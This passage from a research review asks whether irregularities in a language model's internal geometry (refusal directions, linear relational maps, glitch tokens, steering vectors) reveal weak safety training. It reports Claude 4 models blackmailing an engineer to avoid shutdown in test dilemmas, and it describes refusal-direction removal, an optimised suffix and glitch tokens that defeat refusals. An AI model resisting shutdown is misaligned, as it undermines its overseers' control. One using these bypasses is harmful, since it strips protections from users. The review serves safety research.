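# Do inconsistencies in a language model's internal representations reveal poorly learned safety behaviour?

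## The hypothesis and what would count as evidence for it

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. As a model such as Llama or Claude processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a representation, for every token at each of its layers, which are its successive stages of calculation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, have found many patterns in these representations. Those of harmful requests tend to lie in a different region from those of harmless requests, and those of true statements tend to lie apart from those of false ones. For some kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital, a single mathematical rule approximately converts the model's representation of the country into its representation of the capital.

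The patterns in a model's internal representations have exceptions. A rule that works for most countries may fail for a few, and the boundary between harmful and harmless requests may be different for one topic than for the rest. These exceptions may be signs of poor learning. After pretraining a model on general text, developers post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but this second stage cannot cover every case. The internal patterns may break in the cases that post-training covered poorly, and the model may misbehave in those same cases. If so, developers could look for weaknesses in safety training by inspecting the model's internal representations, before a user encounters them.

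### Activations, directions and ways to compare them

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. In a mid-sized model the list has several thousand entries, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Two dimensions, which we can picture, are enough to explain the main ideas.

Suppose a researcher runs a model on a hundred harmful requests and a hundred harmless ones, and averages the activations of each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives

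r = average(harmful) − average(harmless),

an arrow from the middle of the harmless cloud to the middle of the harmful one. Researchers call this a difference of means. The direction in which it points is a concept direction, in this case for harmfulness, or for whatever else happens to separate the two sets. (If the harmful requests in the sample were also longer, r would partly be a direction for length.)

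The projection of an activation x onto r is the distance x reaches along r. It equals (x · r) / |r|, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and |r| is the length of r. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows and ignores their lengths. It equals (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. For example, the arrows (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, even though the second is ten times as long.

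A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry in the activation vector by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the property as present if the sum passes a threshold. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

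Researchers often evaluate probes and other scores by their AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. In a typical example, *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (2026) uses the distance between a prompt's activations and those of answerable prompts to pick out prompts that have no answer. On mathematics problems, the AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.84 across three models, meaning that the distance ranked about four in five random pairs correctly, but it gave no reliable signal on factual questions.

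### The refusal direction

Refusal is the concept direction that matters most for safety research, and work on it starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network). For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference of means between the two sets at every layer, for each token between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply.

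That produced many candidate directions, which they tested on 32 further instructions of each kind. They chose the direction whose removal suppressed refusal most, provided that adding it induced refusal and removing it left the model's output on harmless requests almost unchanged. They excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent little more than the opening word of "I cannot".

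Removing the direction means subtracting each activation's component along r. After removal, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding r to the activations made models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Removing r had little effect on general ability. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than 1% on average, though every model lost between 1 and 6 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

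This is stronger evidence than a probe can provide, because the experimenters changed the internal quantity and saw the behaviour change with it. But Arditi and colleagues removed harmful prompts that a model seemed unlikely to refuse from their validation and test sets, so the results describe requests on which safety training had already worked, not its weak spots. They also left open what the direction represents, which might be refusal, harm, danger, or something without a simple name.

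Later work suggests that a single direction doesn't fully describe refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests for help with crime, questions too incomplete to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. A single refusal direction is therefore best treated as a useful first approximation, and we should expect some departure from it even in a model that works properly.

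### Thin training, irregular geometry, failed behaviour

The behaviour of Claude 4 models, made by the AI company Anthropic, gives one reason to suspect that safety training is patchy. In fictional ethical dilemmas, the models sometimes took drastic actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, and concluded that a gap in the safety training was largely to blame. Most of the safety data consisted of ordinary chats in which the model used no tools, but in the dilemmas it acted as an agent, reading email and sending messages. The paper suggests that in situations the safety data didn't cover, the model fell back on what pretraining had led it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story.

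Filling the gap directly, by training on some 10,000 transcripts of good conduct in very similar dilemmas, reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Better-written data of the same kind improved the test score much more, but training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. The problem persists in newer models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also sees reason to study models' internals, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less than it used to.

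These findings link thin training to bad behaviour, but they don't cover the geometry of the model's internal representations. The hypothesis makes that geometry the intermediate step. It claims first that thin training causes an irregularity in the representations, and second that the irregularity marks where behaviour fails.

Either link can fail without the other. Irregularities have causes besides thin training, so the first link may not hold. For example, a question with a missing detail and a request for hateful text call for different sorts of refusal, and a model might represent them differently however thorough its training was. The second link fails if a model represents a topic oddly but still handles it well. Both links may also appear to hold when neither does, because some topics are harder than others. Hard topics might be scarce in the training data, irregularly represented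 inside the model and prone to error, even if the scarcity doesn't cause the irregularities and the irregularities don't cause the errors.

### Three kinds of consistency violation

A consistency violation is a place where an internal pattern that holds elsewhere breaks. The term covers three different events.

One example concerns relations between things, such as "capital of". Researchers can fit a linear map, called a linear relational embedding, that takes the activation for France to a point near the activation for Paris. The map multiplies an activation by a table of numbers and adds a fixed vector. A violation is a country that the map takes to a point not near the activation for its capital.

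Another inconsistency is a turned direction, where the difference of means for a single topic, language or kind of refusal has a cosine well below 1 with the usual direction. The 11 refusal directions reported by Joad and colleagues are examples.

Alternatively, the direction may stay the same while the projection shifts. The direction still separates harmful from harmless requests in general, but some harmful requests have a smaller projection onto it than they should. Arditi and colleagues recorded a case in a small Qwen model. When they took harmful instructions and appended a string that an algorithm had optimised to defeat refusal, the activations lost most of their alignment with the refusal direction and came to resemble those of harmless requests. A random string of the same length had no such effect. This result comes from one model and one string, which was found by deliberate search,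 so it is not evidence that the model had too little training on the subjects of those requests.

### A worked example with four groups

The second and third kinds of violation are easy to confuse, as a toy model with two-dimensional activations can illustrate. Its activations average (0, 0) on harmless requests and (4, 0) on ordinary harmful requests, Group A, so the usual direction points along the first axis. The model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2. Three more groups of harmful requests each have their own average. An auditor who cannot see the refusal rule flags any group whose direction has a cosine below 0.8 with the usual one.

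| Group | Average activation | Cosine with usual direction | Projection | What the model does | Cosine check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 1 | 4 | refuses | correct silence |
| B | (1.5, 0.2) | 0.99 | 1.5 | complies | miss |
| C | (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | complies | correct alarm |
| D | (3, 3) | 0.71 | 3 | refuses | false alarm |

Group B points in nearly the right direction but does not extend far enough along the first axis for the model to refuse. Its cosine is 1.5 divided by √(1.5² + 0.2²), or 0.99, so the check passes it. The check is right to flag group C, which differs from harmless requests along an axis that has no bearing on refusal. Group D has the same component along that axis as C, perhaps because its requests share some technical vocabulary, but it also extends far enough along the first axis for the model to refuse. Changing the threshold does not fix the check, because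 any threshold high enough to flag B at 0.99 would also flag D at 0.71.

Yet this check has a respectable-looking AUROC of 0.75, because the cosine correctly orders three of the four pairs that match a failing group (B or C) with a sound one (A or D). The AUROC alone does not show that the check misses one of the two failing groups and flags one of the two sound ones.

An average also leaves out the variation between requests. If the first coordinate of individual requests in Group B followed a bell curve with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, the model would still refuse about 31% of them. Real failures are often partial in this way.

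Studies of real models have found rough counterparts to the miss and the false alarm. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) scored 14 models by how widely their activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The score correlated with compliance at r = −0.546, which accounts for about 30% of the variation between models. Two models, including a version of Gemma with its refusals removed, passed the safety threshold but complied 100% and 97% of the time. Their outcome resembles Group B's, but the mechanism differs because their internal separation was wide. The results of Joad and colleagues are closer to Group D. Adding any of their 11 directions raised refusals of harmful and benign requests along much the same curve, and the directions differed mostly in the style of refusal they produced. Removing directions did show a difference,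 since the model without the safety direction still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

Projection, unlike cosine, sorts all four toy groups correctly, because refusal in the example is defined to depend only on the first coordinate. An auditor examining a real model would not be given that rule.

### What the evidence has to show

A measure of internal irregularity counts as evidence only if it predicts failures on examples that were not used to build it. This is a stricter test than it sounds, because in spaces with thousands of dimensions a probe can fit even meaningless labels. If 256 activations with 4,000 entries each are labelled at random, some linear probe will almost always separate them without error. Only new examples would show that the probe has no predictive value. New examples of the same type may also be too easy a test,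 since one signal worked for mathematics but vanished on factual questions.

The measure also has to outperform simpler ones, because otherwise it adds work without adding information. Arditi and colleagues describe a simpler measure that takes very little compute. It adds up the probabilities that a model assigns, before it writes anything, to the tokens that usually begin its refusals. This is a form of output confidence, and it doesn't require examining the model's internal representations. An auditor may learn little more from a projection onto the refusal direction, taken at the last token before the reply. Another simple method is to run the model several times and check whether it behaves the same way. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models attempted identical tasks repeatedly. Accuracy was 82% to 87% where a model's runs followed at most two different sequences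 of actions, and 41% to 65% where they followed four or more.

The false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases that a check flags, also matters. If 20 topics in 1,000 are under-trained, a check that catches 80% of them and flags 10% of the rest raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven is correct. Sampling error alone can produce false alarms, because a direction estimated from a few dozen prompts will vary with the choice of prompts. One way to measure this variation is to split the prompts for a single topic at random, compute a direction from each half, and see how far the cosine between the two falls below 1. Joad and colleagues, who used 32 prompts on each side, repeated their estimates on separate batches where they had enough data.

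A study that calls a behaviour "under-trained" must also show that the model received too little training signal, or too weak a signal, to learn the behaviour reliably. The geometry of the model's representations can't establish this alone. Kutasov and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they changed the training data and measured the effect on behaviour. Their results also suggest that under-training is not the same as having few examples. Rewriting the transcripts so that the assistant reasoned about its values as well as acting properly reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, compared with 15% for the plainer version. Three million tokens of conversations in which the model advised users on their own dilemmas worked as well as roughly 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the test, and generalised better to other audits.

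Factors other than the safety data may also shape a model's safety behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models identical alignment training, but the models ended up with different values because they had trained on different documents beforehand. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) compared repeated training runs that reached similar ability at their tasks and found that the resulting models differed widely in how readily they admitted failure, a behaviour the training objective did not cover. A gap in one model's honesty may therefore be due to chance in a single run, and attributing it to the training data requires several runs on each version of the data.

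## Factual relations and rare tokens: does thin training data leave an internal trace?

Nobody can say how much training went into most of a model's behaviour, but for facts it is easier to measure. When a developer publishes a model's training text, a researcher can count how often "France" and "Paris" appear together, then check how regularly the model gets from one to the other. Facts have little to do with safety, but they allow a direct test of the claim that thin training causes irregularities inside a model. Single tokens allow an even more direct test, because each has its own entry in the model's weights and an exact count in the data.

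### Replacing the model with a linear map

The usual method for facts comes from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Miles Davis, "plays the instrument" and trumpet. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it computes an activation s in a middle layer at the last token of the name. In the last layer, at the word "the", it computes another activation, o, and from that it picks the next word. If F stands for everything the model does between the two, then

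o = F(s, c),

where c is the surrounding text that supplies the relation. F passes through many nonlinear layers, so there is no guarantee that anything simple could replace it.

Calculus provides a linear approximation to any smooth function near a chosen point. If s₀ is the activation for one particular musician, then for another musician whose activation s is close to it,

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀).

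W is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly. Multiplying out gives Ws + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀.

A map fitted at one musician may suit only that musician. Hernandez and colleagues therefore computed W and b at eight examples of each relation and averaged them:

W = average of Wᵢ, and b = average of (F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Wᵢsᵢ).

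Suppose activations were single numbers and F(s) = s². At s = 1 the slope is 2 and the intercept is 1 − 2 = −1. At s = 3 the slope is 6 and the intercept is 9 − 18 = −9. Averaging the slopes and intercepts gives W = 4 and b = −5. At s = 2 the resulting linear map returns 3, close to the true value of 4, but at s = 6 it returns 19 when the true value is 36. The error at s = 6 is large because the function curves away from the line, not because anything is wrong with the function there.

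In real models the averaged W understates how much o changes from one subject to the next. For the four relations that Hernandez and colleagues measured, the actual change was on average 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as W implied. They connect this with layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard size, and they correct for it by multiplying W by a constant β. The finished linear relational embedding, or LRE, is

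LRE(s) = βWs + b.

One of two ways to score the map is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same top answer. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, faithfulness averaged 43% with β = 1 and 59% with β = 2.25, the value Hernandez and colleagues adopted.

Causality tests whether the map can be run backwards to change the model's answer. To make the model give Miles Davis a guitar, the experimenter takes the output activation o′ from a prompt about a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and computes

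Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o).

Adding Δs to the activation for Miles Davis should make "guitar" the model's top answer. Causality is the share of such edits that succeed. In practice, the experimenters used an approximate inverse that leaves out the weakest directions of W, where noise would overwhelm the edit. Both scores are based only on the first token of the answer.

A high score on either measure means that a linear map describes what the model does, whether or not the model is right. If a model wrongly gives the tuba as Miles Davis's instrument and the map does too, that counts as a success for faithfulness.

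Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, covering more than 10,000 facts, word forms and common associations. For almost half of the relations in GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60%. The map did very well on the superlative forms of adjectives (about 93%) and on capital cities (about 84%). For the chief executives of companies, no linear method they tried got above 6%, although GPT-J correctly named the executives of 69 companies. They suggested that a relation with so many possible answers may need a more complicated encoding, spread over several layers. They tested each map only on facts that the model had answered correctly, so in every recorded failure, the map failed to reproduce an answer that the model got right.

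### Counting the training data

Earlier work had not explained why some relations have good maps and others don't. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) looked for the reason in the training text. The researchers used two sizes of OLMo, a model family whose developers publish the training data and tools for reconstructing the order in which it was used. They also used GPT-J, whose training data is public but whose training order they could not reconstruct.

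For OLMo, Merullo and colleagues counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, a fixed-length stretch of text. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and other terms, which took about a day on 900 processors. For GPT-J, they counted co-occurrences within whole documents. A co-occurrence only approximates a statement of the fact, since a hotel advertisement might mention both Paris and France without calling Paris the capital. Earlier work had found the approximation accurate for factual relations.

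They then fitted an LRE for each of about two dozen factual relations, at eight points in OLMo's training. They preferred causality to faithfulness as the measure of quality, because faithfulness can look high when a half-trained model gives the same word for every subject. In OLMo 7B, the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects occurred together correlated with causality at 0.82. The correlation was lower for counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59), so how often the two terms appear together seems to matter more than how common either one is.

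Good maps appeared fairly consistently above a certain co-occurrence count. Average causality passed 0.9 at roughly 1,000 co-occurrences per pair in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, the point in training at which a relation reached its threshold made little difference. Some relations had good maps after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training. The smallest model needed the most exposure, which suggests that the threshold depends partly on the model, though three models are too few to establish this.

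This is good evidence that thin data and irregular geometry go together, but, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that one causes the other. A causal test would mean retraining the model with some facts made rarer, which they didn't have the resources to do. Common facts also differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, countries and their largest cities appear often in text, but they also have short, distinctive names. Some relations below the threshold had good maps, so a low count doesn't guarantee a bad map.

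The main analysis covers factual relations only. In a supplementary test on eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation fell to 0.42. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the counts were inaccurate, because text can explain what a historian does without using the phrase "researching history". Examples in the training data were harder to count even for these relations, which differ only slightly from facts about named people and places.

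### Working backwards from the map to the data

A developer looking for gaps in training would have to reason in the opposite direction, from an irregular map to thin data. Merullo and colleagues also tried this. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how often a term occurred in the training data. Its inputs were measures of LRE quality and the language model's probabilities for the correct answers. They tested it on relations it had not seen and counted an estimate as correct if it fell within a factor of ten of the true count.

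Within OLMo 7B, about 70% of the estimates for objects were correct, about 30 percentage points more than when using only measures of the model's output. Estimates for subject–object pairs were barely better than guessing the average. In a harder test, the regression was fitted on one model and applied to the other, as would be necessary for a model whose training data is secret.

| Count to estimate | Model tested | With LRE measures | With output measures only | Guessing the average |
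|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object alone | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object alone | OLMo 7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject and object together | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject and object together | OLMo 7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The figures have uncertainties of 7 to 17 percentage points. The estimates for pairs look fairly accurate only because most pairs have similar counts, so the average is a good guess.

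The weak result is the important one here. How often "Paris" occurs in the data is a poor guide to how thoroughly a model learned any particular fact about Paris. Judging that requires the count for the pair, and the LRE adds little information about it. Individual estimates can also be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the regression estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

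### Broken maps with right answers

In most relations, a better map accompanied more accurate answers. By the end of OLMo's training, causality and accuracy were within 11 percentage points of each other on average. The clearest exception was the relation between a star and its constellation. OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt contained five examples, but causality was 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times on average in the whole dataset.

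The thin data and poor linear map fit the hypothesis well, but the model still answered most of the questions correctly, presumably by some route that a single map doesn't capture. An auditor who took the poor map as a sign of ignorance would have raised a false alarm. Relations between products and the companies that make them showed the same mismatch, also with low counts. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts.

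Early in OLMo's training, the mismatch was sometimes reversed, with the regular pattern forming before accuracy caught up. At one stage, the map from a dish to its country of origin had a causality of 65% while the model's accuracy was only 42%.

Hernandez and colleagues deliberately misled GPT-J with nearly 12,000 prompts that repeated a false statement, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the same sentence. It gave the true answer only 2% of the time. But when they applied the map for the relation to the activation for "England", the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases. The internal pattern had survived in many of the cases where the behaviour failed, so a search for broken patterns would have missed them.

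### Other reasons for a map to fail

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, by Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), offers a different explanation of why relations vary. It proposes that success depends largely on what the model's representation of the subject contains before anyone asks about a relation.

To test this, Rohweder and colleagues gave OLMo 3 7B the neutral prompt "France is known for", and similar prompts for other subjects. They used Jacobians averaged over other subjects of the same type to convert each subject's activation into a ranking of every token in the vocabulary, then checked how high the model's answer to the actual question ranked. "Paris" might rank near the top for France, even though the prompt doesn't mention capitals. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness. A linear map seems to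 find capitals easily because a country's representation already carries its capital prominently. A person's representation rarely carries their father's name in the same way.

The correlation was lower in each of six other models, ranging from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. It was also sensitive to formatting in Qwen3 8B, where adding a single line break before the prompt raised it from 0.34 to 0.66.

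This account competes with the one based on frequency, but both may be true, since repeated exposure could be what makes an answer prominent. Rohweder and colleagues tested frequency directly on OLMo 3. Faithfulness correlated at only about 0.46 with the number of documents that mention both subject and object, and at 0.57 with the number that mention the object. Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82, but the figures are not directly comparable because they used causality instead of faithfulness, an older model, a different way of counting and a different type of correlation. The difference in results suggests that the strength of the link depends on such choices.

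Faithfulness also depends on how many subjects share an answer, which has nothing to do with training. Dozens of athletes play each sport, so a map has only a few possible answers and can often reach the right one by elimination. Nearly every father, mother and chief executive is the answer for only one subject, and faithfulness for these relations was between 5% and 7%. A developer who sorted relations by faithfulness would find these at the bottom, however much training data covered them.

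Rohweder and colleagues also found flaws in the dataset that all of this work relies on. The scores use only the first token, so "University" counts as correct for anyone who attended a university whose name begins with that word. The model gave that token for 54 of 91 people. For two relations whose answers are years, faithfulness was initially 100% because the tokenizer had put a separate space before each year, and both the model and the map were correctly predicting the space. After a correction, faithfulness was 74% and 79%. Without the correction, the main correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

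Awkward star names, as well as thin data, may contribute to the poor map for constellations. From the star name "rho01 Cnc", the readout produced words about machining, apparently because CNC is also the abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools.

A smaller experiment in the same work comes closer to what an auditor would want, because it compares facts within a single relation. Rohweder and colleagues used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model correctly named both. The map for capitals gave the right answer for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 they had added, which are rarer in text. Its errors included Paris as the capital of both Ivory Coast and Morocco, although the model itself had answered correctly for all 22 countries. This pattern is expected if rarity weakens the linear structure, but if rarity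 made no difference, a gap at least this large in this direction would still occur by chance about one time in twelve.

### Failures of the measuring instrument

Some breaks in the pattern come from the LRE method. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, compared it with a linear probe trained directly on a model's answer probabilities. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B about the language and tense of sentences, whether each was true, and whether it stated an opinion or a fact. The probe reproduced both models' answers about tense well, but the LRE failed to. The LRE came close to the probe only on truth, and it was sensitive to the choice of β.

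The results also depended on the layer. In Llama, a probe could detect language and tense in early layers, but truth and subjectivity were clearest in the middle ones. When Valer and colleagues varied the answer choices for the question about truth (true or false, valid or invalid, yes or no), the results changed little in Llama but a lot in Gemma, mostly in its earlier layers. Hernandez and colleagues had found only small effects when they reworded four relations for GPT-J. An auditor who examined one layer with one wording could therefore report a break that would disappear with a different layer or wording.

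Valer and colleagues also found that Llama was no better at telling opinions from facts than a rule that always picks the more common label. Yet a linear probe on Llama's middle layers predicted its answers with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.88. A model can therefore be consistently wrong while its internal representations look orderly, so geometry alone won't reveal the errors.

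Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, give a mathematical explanation of why a simplified model with one layer would encode facts linearly. Suppose the model has to learn R facts about each of N subjects. It could store them in a large lookup table with N × R entries. Alternatively, it could write all R answers into the subject's vector, one component for each relation, and use a small network to select the component needed to answer the question. The second method needs vectors of length 6R log N + 1, which grows very slowly with the number of subjects. It also makes each answer easy to extract with a linear map.

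Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on random facts, and the models did learn this arrangement. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, they memorised every fact once their vectors had 128 entries. Models whose subject vectors stayed fixed at random values needed 512 entries.

When the vectors were too short, with 24 to 48 entries, about four in five errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, as if a model had given someone's occupation when asked for their birthplace. The facts in this experiment did not differ in frequency, so the models made these errors because they lacked space, not data. In a real model, such crowding could look much like under-training. Ravfogel and colleagues found linearly readable facts in five pretrained language models, but their theory leaves out differences in frequency, so it can't explain the thresholds in OLMo.

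### Tokens that a model has hardly seen

Rare tokens avoid most of these difficulties. Developers usually build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before they train the model, and often from different text. The vocabulary can then contain tokens that hardly ever occur in the model's training data, such as the famous "SolidGoldMagikarp". When a prompt includes such a token, the model may fail to repeat it, produce garbled text or respond to something else, which is why people call them glitch tokens.

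*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) finds these tokens by inspecting the model's weights. Every token has a row of numbers in the input embedding matrix, which the model looks up when it reads the token. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every training step. Training updates counteract this shrinkage for common tokens, but a token that never appears gets no such updates, so its row shrinks towards zero. A row of values unusually close to zero therefore suggests that the token was missing from the training data.

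Models also have an output matrix, with a row for each token that they use to score it as a possible next word. At every step, training pushes down the scores of tokens that are not the correct next word. Tokens that are never correct all receive much the same push, so their rows end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens that they know to be unused to get a reference vector u. For every other token, they compute a distance of 1 minus the cosine similarity between its output row and u, and they flag tokens with a small distance as possibly undertrained. They rely on this indicator when a model uses a single matrix for both input and output.

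They checked these indicators against both training data and model behaviour. In an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, the indicators correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in training, and not only for the rarest tokens. The behavioural check used repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token very likely to come next. A token failed if its probability never reached 1%.

Land and Bartolo tested 49,575 OLMo tokens in this way, and 191 failed. The 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious from the weights included 175 of those failures. The indicator thus caught 92% of the failures and wrongly flagged only 1.7% of the sound tokens. But only 18% of the flagged tokens failed, because failures are so rare. Some of the other flagged tokens may still cause trouble, since the check was deliberately strict.

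Comparisons between models support a causal reading, though the models differ in more than their training text. GPT-J uses the tokenizer of the older GPT-2 but was trained on different text. Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 under-trained tokens in GPT-J and 67 in the largest GPT-2 model they tested. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was on the list for GPT-J but not for GPT-2. They confirmed only 10 in GPT-NeoX, whose developers built the tokenizer from the same dataset they used to train the model.

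The trace still depends on how the developers trained the model. They trained the first version of OLMo without weight decay, so the lengths of its input rows did not indicate which tokens had little training data, and only the output rows were usable. Anyone applying the method needs access to the weights and some knowledge of the training procedure.

### Finding and repairing glitch tokens since 2024

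*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports of glitch tokens in models as recent as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Recent detection methods use a broader set of behavioural tests. Land and Bartolo tested whether a model could reproduce a token. *GlitchPatch* also tests whether the model can spell the token and count its characters, and classifies the token as a glitch if the model fails any of the three tests.

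By this definition, between 12% and 20% of the vocabulary is faulty in the ten models they tested, whereas Land and Bartolo typically found 0.1% to 1%. Much of the gap must come from the definition, since a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens failed only the counting test. The broader definition covers more errors, but it is a weaker guide to which tokens lacked training.

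GlitchPatch, the repair method from Tang and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and alters only how the text is split. When a glitch token appears in a prompt, GlitchPatch replaces it with other tokens that spell exactly the same characters, using the split that worked best for that token in advance testing. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens and caused no new failures among normal ones. The model could evidently handle most of these strings when they were split into familiar pieces, so the fault lay with the particular token. GlitchEdit, an earlier method that rewrites the embedding entries of the affected tokens, fixed 58% in the same comparison. That also places much of the fault in the embedding entries, which Land and Bartolo inspect.

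In one safety test, Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each model. The models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of the requests before the repair and 6.1% after it, although the text of the requests was the same. Some of the unsafe responses therefore depended on the faulty tokens. But Tang and colleagues had identified those tokens by their behaviour rather than by how often they occurred in training, so the result doesn't connect the unsafe responses to thin data.

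### Why harm is a harder case

An investigator studying a token knows which row of weights to inspect, can count every occurrence of the token in the training data, and can test the model on a task with an obvious right answer. The way training works also gives a reason to expect the row for a rarely seen token to shrink or drift towards the others. An investigator studying a fact still knows the right answer, but can only estimate the count, and the pattern belongs to a whole relation rather than to a single fact.

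No single row of weights stores a concept such as harm, so researchers have to estimate a direction for it from prompts they choose themselves. Training examples of harm are also hard to count, since a request for help with a crime may contain no alarming words. Even an accurate count might not be very useful, because Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of training examples also depends heavily on their content. People also disagree about which borderline requests a model should refuse.

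The results on facts and tokens concern pretraining, but a topic that is common in pretraining can be rare in safety training. A model may have been pretrained on a lot of text about fraud, and so have a detailed and regular representation of it, but have been trained on very few examples of refusing to help with it. Counting how often fraud appears in the training text would then make the topic look well covered despite the shortage of refusal examples.

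## Steering vectors and image classifiers: do geometric measures predict behaviour?

Even if thin training leaves a trace inside a model, the trace helps a developer only if it predicts behaviour. Researchers have compared geometric measures directly with behaviour in two settings. In language models, they have tried to predict which behaviours they can change by adding a vector to the activations. In image classifiers, they have tried to predict how well a network will handle kinds of object missing from its training data. Neither outcome is a safety failure, but both comparisons test whether geometry can predict behaviour, and under what conditions.

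### Directional agreement

Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding a vector to their activations. This technique, called steering, works for many other behaviours, and the usual way to make the vector starts from questions with two possible answers. A researcher runs the model on question i twice, once followed by the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other answer, and subtracts one activation from the other:

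dᵢ = activation(with the behaviour) − activation(without it).

The average of these differences is the steering vector s. To steer the model, the researcher adds λs to its activations, where the multiplier λ sets the strength.

Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and their mean:

agreement = average of (dᵢ · s) / (|dᵢ| |s|).

Suppose three questions give the differences (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), each of length 1. Their mean is (0.8, −0.07), with length 0.80. Their cosines with the mean are about 1.00, 0.75 and 0.66, so the directional agreement, which is the average of these cosines, is about 0.80. If the differences were (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), they would almost cancel, and the agreement would be only 0.07.

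In both examples the agreement equals the length of the mean, as it does whenever all the differences have length 1. Low agreement therefore tends to go with a short steering vector. Agreement rarely falls to zero, because each difference is part of the mean. For 250 differences of equal length in unrelated directions, agreement would be about 1/√250, or 0.06.

### Which behaviours respond to steering

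In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether directional agreement predicts how well steering works. They used one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about its attitudes and behaviour, such as whether it would consent to a change in its goals. For each set, they computed a steering vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

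Before a model chooses its next token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. Braun and colleagues measured the model's leaning towards a behaviour as

m = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(answer without it),

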